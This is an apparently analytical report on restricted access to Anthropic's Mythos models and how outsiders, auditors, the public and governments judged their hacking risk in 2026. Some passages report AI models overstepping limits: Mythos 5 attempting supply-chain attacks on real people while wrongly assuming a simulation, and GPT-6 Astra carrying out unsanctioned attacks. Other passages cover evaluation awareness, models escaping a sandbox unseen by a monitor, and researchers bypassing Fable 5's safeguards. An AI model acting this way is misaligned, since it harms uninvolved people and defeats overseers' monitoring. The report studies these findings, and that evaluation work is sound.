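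The security firm XBOW used a team of ten experts to test how well models find flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting them, The Decoder reported. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. In XBOW's comparison, Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5, or roughly 92% and 88% of the flaws. The difference would help defenders, though GPT-5.5 was not far behind.

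### Repeating the showcased finds

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview with examples of flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. The public patch shows that the flaw existed, but not that finding it took a model this strong. Outsiders can test this by giving the same code to a public model and seeing whether it finds the flaw too.

When outsiders test whether another model can find an announced flaw, the result depends heavily on how much of the code they give it. If they give it only the few lines that contain the flaw, they have already done the search, which is most of the work in an operating system with millions of lines. A correct answer then shows only that the model can recognise the flaw, and even that means little unless the model also judges the repaired lines to be safe. Giving it the whole program is fairer, but a failure may only mean that the outsiders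 spent too little or wrote poor instructions. A model trained after the announcement may also succeed because its training data described the flaw.

ExploitBench is a controlled version of part of this experiment, though it uses flaws in V8 instead of the ones Anthropic showcased. According to Anthropic, all the language models tested could reach or trigger the flaws they were given. Only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage, building the means to control memory inside V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview reached the highest tier, full control, on 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on two. Public models could thus reach or trigger the flaws but seldom use them to gain full control. Because the benchmark supplies the flaws, it does not test whether a public model would have found them.

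Showing that a cheap model recognises a famous bug does not refute Anthropic's claim. But Anthropic's examples don't show how often its model searched and found nothing. A convincing comparison would run both models over the same complete programs, with the same budget, and count false alarms as well as real bugs.

### A model that suspects a test

A model that takes over a simulated network without cheating has shown that it can, so tests of skill are fairly robust in that respect. Tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, are more fragile because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

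The figure means that AISI had very few cases in which the model plainly took the situation to be real, but it does not show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and a judge scored how far those signs were connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate in the system card of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the reassuring results.

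A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. In July, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target relies on) against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

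### OpenAI's own ratings

Less outside evidence has been published on OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on its own scale, and the scores it published for GPT-6 Cyber in November come from its own tests.

AISI later tested Astra in simulations and reported on 28 September that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding is important, but it doesn't show how well Astra can break into a defended system. As of late November, AISI's list of publications included no test of the hacking ability of Astra or GPT-6 Cyber. *Updates*, the list kept by the evaluation group METR, included pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but none of Astra or GPT-6 Cyber.

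Some tests may have been run but not published. AISI, for example, estimated in February how fast hacking ability was growing but didn't publish the estimate until the spring. Still, AISI published its own hacking tests of GPT-5.5 within about two weeks of that model's release, and the public has no comparable results for the model that OpenAI considers more dangerous. CAISI is unlikely to provide any, since the US government has ordered its testers to stop publishing.

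A company can have reasons to exaggerate how dangerous its product is. A high danger rating advertises the product to security teams, and it can justify restrictions that the company wants for other reasons. OpenAI may well be right about Astra, but it has a stake in the rating, and outsiders can't rerun the tests with the safeguards off.

### Auditing the evidence

An auditor can see things that tests of the finished model would not reveal, such as internal forecasts, staff surveys and the results of unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit based in California, has done most of this work at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on how far AI was automating the company's research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's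 small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

In October, Anthropic gave METR far more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that METR's team of six got office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

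The main result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concerns the speed of AI research, not hacking, but faster research brings the next hacking-capable model sooner. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising either.

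Readers can check only part of this argument. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that fact, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The public evidence consists mainly of benchmark scores, and METR's estimates from these vary widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method. The figure for all developers together is 1.4.

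The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the redacted evidence strengthens METR's case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he reads METR as implying that it published only the part of its argument it was allowed to. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Readers who trust METR can give its conclusion more weight, but they cannot judge how another competent analyst would have interpreted the same evidence.

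Anthropic said the redactions protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This reason for secrecy has no set end date, unlike the reason for withholding details of an unpatched flaw. Anthropic can argue, perhaps sincerely, that speeding up its rivals would be dangerous for everyone. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

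The audit found a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was perhaps not false, but it left out the most important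 uncertainty, and nobody could have known this without seeing both versions.

Not every audit is heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. METR reported that no information important to its conclusions was redacted, except where it noted otherwise. The November assessment was probably redacted more heavily in large part because it covered how Anthropic improves its models, which is closer to a trade secret.

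Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditors need a definite claim to verify, but AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that evidence could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If auditors have to rely on judgment and the evidence stays hidden, other researchers cannot improve on that judgment, and no common standard can develop.

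### Who sets the terms?

The table compares the terms under which five of these checks took place.

| Check | Who granted access | What the checker could not see | Who could block or cut the publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | How the model performs against active defenders | AISI does not state this in its two posts on the model |
| CAISI's ExploitBench scores, cited by Mosk | For Mythos Preview, Anthropic, since the model was not public | Whether the model would find such flaws unaided | The US government, which has since stopped its testers from publishing |
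| METR's October review of misalignment risk | Anthropic | Anything outside the company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment | Anthropic | How Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety | Anthropic could redact anything not public, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Mosk's study of CVE records | Nobody had to | Flaws that no one has published, and whether users installed the patches | No developer |

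The October review in the third row is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had a veto but did not use it or make any redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This speaks well of the company, but the public record would not show whether it had blocked another review completely.

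The newer terms are better because METR can at least describe what is missing, but they still have limits. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic gave METR free use of the models but did not pay it. However, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Few people have the skills for such an audit, and AI companies want to hire them.

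A government body may also have to keep a developer's secrets. In a study published in December, AISI tested whether models could escape a weak simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (It refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs, counting refusals.) The newest model in the study succeeded in 32% of its attempts, but AISI gives only its code name, DERWENT, and doesn't identify the developer. The public therefore can't ask the developer what it has done about this result.

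### Results in the world

Outsiders can study public records without permission. Mosk did not need the consent of Anthropic or its partners to count CVE records, and anyone can repeat the count. Public records can also show signs of a program before it is announced. The Glasswing firms' published flaws nearly doubled in March 2026, when the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview but Anthropic had not yet announced the program. By June, the number was more than four times its 2025 average.

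However, an outsider who noticed the rise in March could hardly have explained it, because a CVE record does not normally identify the model that found the flaw. Outsiders can also use the records to test only the claim that restricted models help defenders. The records cannot confirm that GPT-6 Astra deserves its Critical rating, or that Mythos 5.2 would be safe if someone stole a partner's account. If such a claim is wrong, the evidence will be an attack, which will come too late to guide the decision about access.

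## What has restricted access done to public understanding of the risk?

People who cannot test a restricted model have to judge it by what its developer publishes and omits. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, mostly in the case of investors judging companies, and their work helps explain how much a developer's silence should worry outsiders.

### What silence tells an audience

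In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that people with private information about quality should almost always disclose it if evidence costs nothing to show and nobody can fake it. Suppose each AI developer knows the quality of its own safeguards on a scale from 0 to 1, and outsiders know only that every value is equally likely. If nobody published anything, outsiders would assume 0.5 for everyone, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing its evidence. The developers still silent would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. That would lower the average of the silent to 0.125, and so on, until only the very worst had nothing to gain. Outsiders could safely treat silence as a sign of poor safeguards, and developers would publish without a law requiring it.

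Ronald Dye found an exception in 1985. In his model, managers sometimes have no information to disclose, and investors cannot tell them apart from managers who are hiding something. The mathematics is the same if a developer has the information but cannot release it, for example because it would reveal unpatched flaws.

Let p be the probability that a developer has to keep its evidence secret, whatever the quality of its safeguards. These developers are silent because they must be, and their average quality is 1/2. The others can choose, and those below some threshold t stay silent. They make up (1 − p)t of all developers, and their average quality is t/2. Outsiders who meet with silence should therefore expect a quality of

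(p/2 + (1 − p)t²/2) / (p + (1 − p)t).

A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this expression must equal t. Rearranging gives

((1 − p)/2)t² + pt − p/2 = 0,

and the positive solution simplifies to t = √p / (1 + √p). If p is 0.5, t is about 0.41. Every developer below 0.41 stays silent, and outsiders judge it at 0.41. A developer whose safeguards are worth 0.1 therefore passes for one four times as good. A developer at 0.9 that really cannot publish also gets 0.41, less than half of what it deserves.

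| Probability that secrecy is necessary | Quality that outsiders assume from silence | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that could have published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

When only a few developers need secrecy, many others can use it as an excuse. If one in ten needs it, nearly one in three stays silent, and most of those could have published. If almost all of them need it, silence hardly counts against anyone, since 0.49 is barely below the average. So a developer that persuades the public that secrecy is usually necessary is judged less harshly for its own silence, whether or not the claim is true.

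### When danger is good advertising

The model applies much better to safeguards than to hacking ability. Developers have reason to hide weak safeguards, which are bad news for everyone. An AI model that can break into almost anything is also bad news for the public, but it may be very attractive to a bank that wants to find its own weak points before attackers do. The essay *Against credulous AI hype* recommends reading AI model releases as advertising for customers and investors, though it accepts that much of their content may be true. A developer could therefore exaggerate what its AI model can do and understate how weak its safeguards are.

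This suspicion existed from the start. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an early news analysis, compared Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous, which drew a great deal of attention. The article found "elements of a publicity stunt" in Anthropic's approach but allowed that the caution might be justified. Both can be true, since a company can benefit from giving an accurate warning.

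The theory also assumes that outsiders can verify what a developer publishes. National security practitioners surveyed in September 2026 thought that even the US government could not verify AI companies' claims (reported in Geller, 2026, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say*).

Developers can also publish some details and withhold others. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data (data that may contain the answers to a test). Readers could notice this only because earlier system cards had included those details. Simula found similar shortcomings at OpenAI and Google, but rated Anthropic's disclosure on contamination above theirs. It also found that Anthropic had added a security measure that lowers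 the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who tests such a model might mistake its deliberately reduced performance for the limit of its ability.

### The April announcement

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most early reports repeated the number, but in the press the claim became thousands of zero-days "in every major operating system and every major web browser", a line that flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* quotes. This shorter version can easily be read as thousands in each. Few readers could have known how many of the flaws a human had confirmed, because Anthropic had not yet reported that figure.

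More reports followed a week later, when AISI published its test results. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model had completed the simulated 32-step attack. The article mentioned that the tests took place under controlled conditions but not that the network had no active defenders. It quoted Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security firm Huntress, who called a government letter to businesses "an alarm bell" and warned that time to prepare was running out faster than expected.

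*That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, was more careful. It mentioned that AISI's test had no defenders, and it placed AISI's findings between hype and dismissal. But it also said that AISI had "debunked extreme fears", which goes too far in the other direction. A test without defenders cannot show that a model would fail against them, so the worst fears remained untested.

Other commentators dismissed the controversy over Mythos. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to the security company Aisle, which claimed that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased.

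In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited its earlier model Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days, some of them decades old, so finding such flaws was not a new ability. He admitted that, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private, it was hard to tell how much better the model was. On the available benchmark, CyberGym, it scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

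Newport was right that earlier models had already shown the ability. But CyberGym scores of 83.1% and 66.6% mean that the new model failed about half as often as the earlier one, and CyberGym was a poor measure of what had changed. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of its targets far more often than GPT-5.5 did. That is evidence against Aisle's claim, at least as LeCun used it, because a cheap model that can recognise a flaw may still be unable to exploit it. LeCun had a stronger case that Anthropic was not unique, since within weeks GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

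### The missing denominators

The best critics accepted that the model found real flaws and asked how often it was wrong. Readers can learn little about a model's accuracy from a count of successes without the total number of attempts or reports. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared Anthropic's examples to a "highlight reel" and pointed out that a model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. It added that similar models often report plausible but imaginary flaws in already repaired code.

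The one relevant figure Anthropic had offered came from contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on just those 198 reviews. The sample's size matters less than how the reports were chosen and what the reviews measured. If Anthropic had picked the 198 at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But a hand-picked sample would show very little about the other reports, and agreement about severity doesn't measure how often the model raised false alarms.

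Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noticed the same gap. She added, in comments reproduced on AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools. She argued that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation served the company's "safety first" image while making its claims harder to check. Henry Ajder, quoted in the same article, considered the claims substantial rather than theatre. The 244-page system card could not settle the matter because, according to flyingpenguin, its cybersecurity section had no count of zero-days, no list of CVE numbers and no false alarm rate.

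Anthropic later supplied some of the missing figures. The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer broke them down:

- The model reported 23,019 flaws.
- It rated 6,202 of these as high or critical in severity.
- People checked 1,752 of the 6,202.
- Of those they checked, 90.6% were real, which makes nearly 1,600.

Ottenheimer rightly objects to quoting the first number as a count of confirmed flaws. Still, if the unchecked reports in the serious group were as reliable as the checked ones, more than 5,600 of them would be real. So Anthropic's claim of "thousands" was probably right, though in April the company had published too little for anyone to know.

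Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, got a much worse result. According to AI Productivity, the model reported five flaws in curl, but only one was real, and it was minor. Stenberg thought the model had done about as well as earlier tools on code from which most of the easy-to-find flaws were already gone.

Success rates of 20% in curl and 90.6% elsewhere can be consistent, because the rate depends partly on how many flaws the code still contains. Suppose a model raises four false alarms in every program of a certain size. In a neglected program it also finds 38 real flaws, so 90% of its reports are correct. In a well-examined program it finds the one remaining flaw, so only 20% are correct, even though it is equally good in both cases. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of code it comes from. AI Productivity similarly complains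 that early coverage of the 271 flaws the model found in Firefox did not separate new flaws from known ones, or severe flaws from trivial ones.

### Too much alarm, and too little

The gap in information lets people make two opposite mistakes, and somebody made each of them in print.

Jim VandeHei of Axios warned of an "infinite warehouse of criminals who never sleep". In *Threat Inflation*, the blogger thinkingaides asked several chatbots to assess this warning. The harshest reply, from Anthropic's Claude, criticized VandeHei for relying on anonymous briefings and a leaked draft. It also cited AISI tests in which the best model completed 22 of 32 attack steps on an undefended network and averaged only 1.4 of 7 in a simulation of industrial equipment.

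VandeHei's image clearly exaggerated what criminals could do in the spring. Even Mythos Preview, which they were not supposed to have, failed to finish the 32 steps in most of its first runs. The rebuttal was also soon outdated. Its figures seem to come from models older than Mythos Preview, and within weeks a later version of Mythos had completed the industrial simulation, so results from one model are weak evidence about the limits of the next.

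An article by a consultant at Airbus Protect, a security company, makes the opposite mistake. In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) suspected that the model had remembered its most famous finds instead of discovering them. The article suggested that the full patch history of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD had probably been in the training data of AI models "since GPT-4", which came out in 2023. This cannot be right, because nobody had reported the flaw before Mythos Preview found it, and OpenBSD patched it only afterwards.

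Jowers's underlying complaint was reasonable. Outsiders could not inspect the instructions Anthropic had given the model, so they could not tell how much human guidance it had received. Contamination is also a real problem for benchmarks built from old, published flaws. But the date of the OpenBSD patch was public. Bad commentary on Mythos came partly from secrecy and partly from failure to check public information.

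### What became known later

In April, people mostly argued about whether to believe Anthropic. The debate became more concrete as evidence arrived from other sources. AISI's tests persuaded Stephenson Harwood, among others, that the company's claims had some substance. In June, the public gained access to Fable 5, a guarded version of the successor model. Mosk's study of vulnerability records then showed that the partners were disclosing far more flaws, but that the number attackers exploited had not measurably increased.

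Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September, and Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reported no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is evidence against the more dramatic predictions, though people often don't know when their data has been stolen from a company. However, the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, counted more reported data breaches in the first half of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Getting Consistently Better At Hacking. Data Breach Notices Are Climbing* (2026).

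October was much worse, and some people in the industry now call it "Black October". *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 firms that respond to attacks, insure against them or sell technology. Most said breaches had risen dramatically, often by 30% to 100% compared with the previous October or the rest of 2026. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

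The survey has weaknesses. Several of the firms sell help after an attack, so they benefit from reports of high demand, and they did not all compare October with the same period. Sophos and Huntress counted about as many incidents as a year earlier, although Huntress's adviser had been alarmed in April. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severity, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the claim that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders.

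It is also unclear how much of the rise AI caused. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham attributed an attack on a government department to AI, and the Canadian government made a similar statement about its own systems, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*. The experts in the Reuters article blamed freely available tools that let models carry out long operations with little human help. If they are right, the attackers did not need Mythos or any other restricted model.

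The autumn therefore partly vindicated both sides. Anthropic had predicted in April that dangerous hacking abilities would soon spread, and six months later many defenders believed they had. People who dismissed the warning as drama look less credible than they did in the summer. But the sceptics who asked for denominators were right to want them, and the October figures do not include them. An increase in breaches does not show how often Mythos Preview raised a false alarm, or how far ahead of public models it was.

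### What the public thinks

Americans were already worried about AI and hacking before the public had heard of Mythos. In a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 US adults, described in Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 85% said they were concerned about "Cyberattacks with AI", but the question offered three degrees of concern and only one answer for people with none. Fifty-eight percent were very or extremely concerned. That October, Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported on a Gallup poll in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

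A year later the worry was still widespread. KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 73% of the 2,545 adults polled by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October 2026 saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 85%, because the questions differed and seeing a high risk is a stronger answer than being somewhat concerned. The October poll also ended before the worst of that month's attacks.

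Finding out whether the Mythos announcement changed minds requires asking the same question before and after it. The closest thing to that is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of US adults. It surveyed 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times.

| Answer in the Annenberg survey | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
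|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the US badly over the next 10 years | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Want more AI regulation than the government has introduced | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Are against building data centers nearby | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

General views of AI barely changed. The survey could have detected a large shift, since it found one in views on data centers. But it had no question about hacking, so worry about that risk may have grown without affecting people's overall opinion of AI. In the summer round, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, but the center had not asked about this in the spring.

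Other polls suggest that most people had other concerns about AI. In a Fox News poll of voters from 17 to 20 April, less than two weeks after the launch, 63% thought AI hurts privacy and 56% thought it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Newcomer's *US public opinion is shifting hard*, a review of 13 polls from that spring, named fear of job losses and a lack of oversight as the main reasons for negative views. By June, only 51% of the 1,690 people in another Verasight poll had heard of Claude, so presumably few had a considered view of its restricted version.

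The dispute over Mythos was therefore largely among specialists, journalists and officials. The wider public had been uneasy about AI for other reasons and was not inclined to leave safety to the companies. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

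## How do policy decisions differ when only some officials have seen the evidence?

Government officials had to act on Mythos Preview within hours of its announcement, although most of them, like the public, could not run it. Some relied on confidential briefings from Anthropic, and a few worked for agencies that had the model. Between April and June 2026, the US government warned the country's largest banks about Mythos Preview, blocked foreigners from using the model's successors, and decided which customers could get a new OpenAI model first. Most of the people affected by these decisions had to trust evidence they could not check.

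### The warning to the banks

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent closed meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, could not attend.

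Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve had access to Mythos when Bessent and Powell met bank CEOs to warn them about cybersecurity risks. A week later the Treasury was still trying to get it, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials before the launch, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell assumed the meeting resulted from those talks. The firm's memo to clients, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's disclosures to describe what Mythos could do. Bessent and Powell may also have had independent advice, but Bloomberg's account of the meeting mentions none.

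The Treasury and the Fed did not explain the meeting to Bloomberg. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox News three days later that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the delay as its own plan to give defenders time, so the public could not tell whether the company or the government would decide when to end it.

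In late June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money. Bessent could have given this more specific reason in April without revealing any particular flaw to attackers. He may have worried that talk of a payments failure would frighten depositors, which is a sensible reason for a finance minister to keep quiet but is unrelated to preventing attacks.

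The public also learned from unnamed sources that bank supervision had changed. On 20 May, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Fed and another bank regulator were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give the banks time to strengthen their systems. The banks probably needed it, but the pause meant regulators would learn less about the banks' defences just as the threat was growing.

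The warning was reasonable given what was known in April. AISI's tests a week later supported Anthropic's main claims, and the warning would have done little harm if they hadn't. Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to patch faster, check their suppliers and tighten access to their systems, and noted that none of these measures was new. A bank that followed this advice would have improved its security even if the threat had been exaggerated.

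### The Bank of England

*Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 16 April that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations. The work had begun before the Mythos announcement nine days earlier, although the timing of the report made it look like a response. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden had described the work in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank was studying how AI investment might affect markets and whether AI trading agents might all sell at once, and it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests.

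Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said that with Mythos, Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and the Bank put the model on the agenda of a group of financial firms and public authorities that it helps to lead. On 22 April the group announced that the industry was "prepared" (Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)). Five weeks later British banks still could not use Mythos to check their own systems (Milliken's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026)). The group may have meant that its members had good general plans for cyber attacks. But it could not have known how many flaws Mythos would find in British banks' software, and the public could not tell from the announcement what "prepared" meant.

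Bailey's later assessment was more cautious and much easier to check. In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), dated 9 July, he cited AISI's published tests of GPT-5.5 and, like AISI, cautioned against applying simulated results to well-defended targets. He also warned that AI could disrupt banks without any attack, because firms that rush out large numbers of patches will make mistakes and cause outages. He explained that he gave only an overall picture because information about individual firms came from confidential supervision.

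He wrote the letter to answer questions from the chair of the Treasury Committee. In the United States, too, a senator's question established that the Fed lacked access. On 15 July Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate that he was still asking for Mythos and other models. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. The Fed declined to comment for the article. Legislators hadn't seen the evidence either, but they could make officials say publicly what they knew and what they lacked.

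### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5, the guarded public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, according to a PBS report by Sy and Hudgins. That same day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, even one living in the United States, use either model. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

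Amazon's researchers had first-hand evidence, and Anthropic could test its own models. Officials had at least Jassy's account. The government publicly cited national security as the reason for the order but gave no details. News reports soon connected the order to Amazon's warning, but the government released very little about what the researchers had found.

Some outside experts saw the research or an analysis of it and were unimpressed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had "any factual basis" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

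This is fairly strong evidence that Amazon's finding did not justify a worldwide shutdown. It is weaker evidence about the order as a whole, because officials may have had intelligence that Stamos had not seen. The finding doesn't obviously explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected users. Critics can rebut only the reasons that leak out, so they can't rule out that the government had others.

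The April warning had caused little disruption, and the public could soon judge it by AISI's results. The June order was far more disruptive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes businesses that had built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Dozens of researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Officials had a good reason not to publish a working method for getting around the safeguards, but they could have described what kind of attack it allowed and why Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale.

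### Customers by approval

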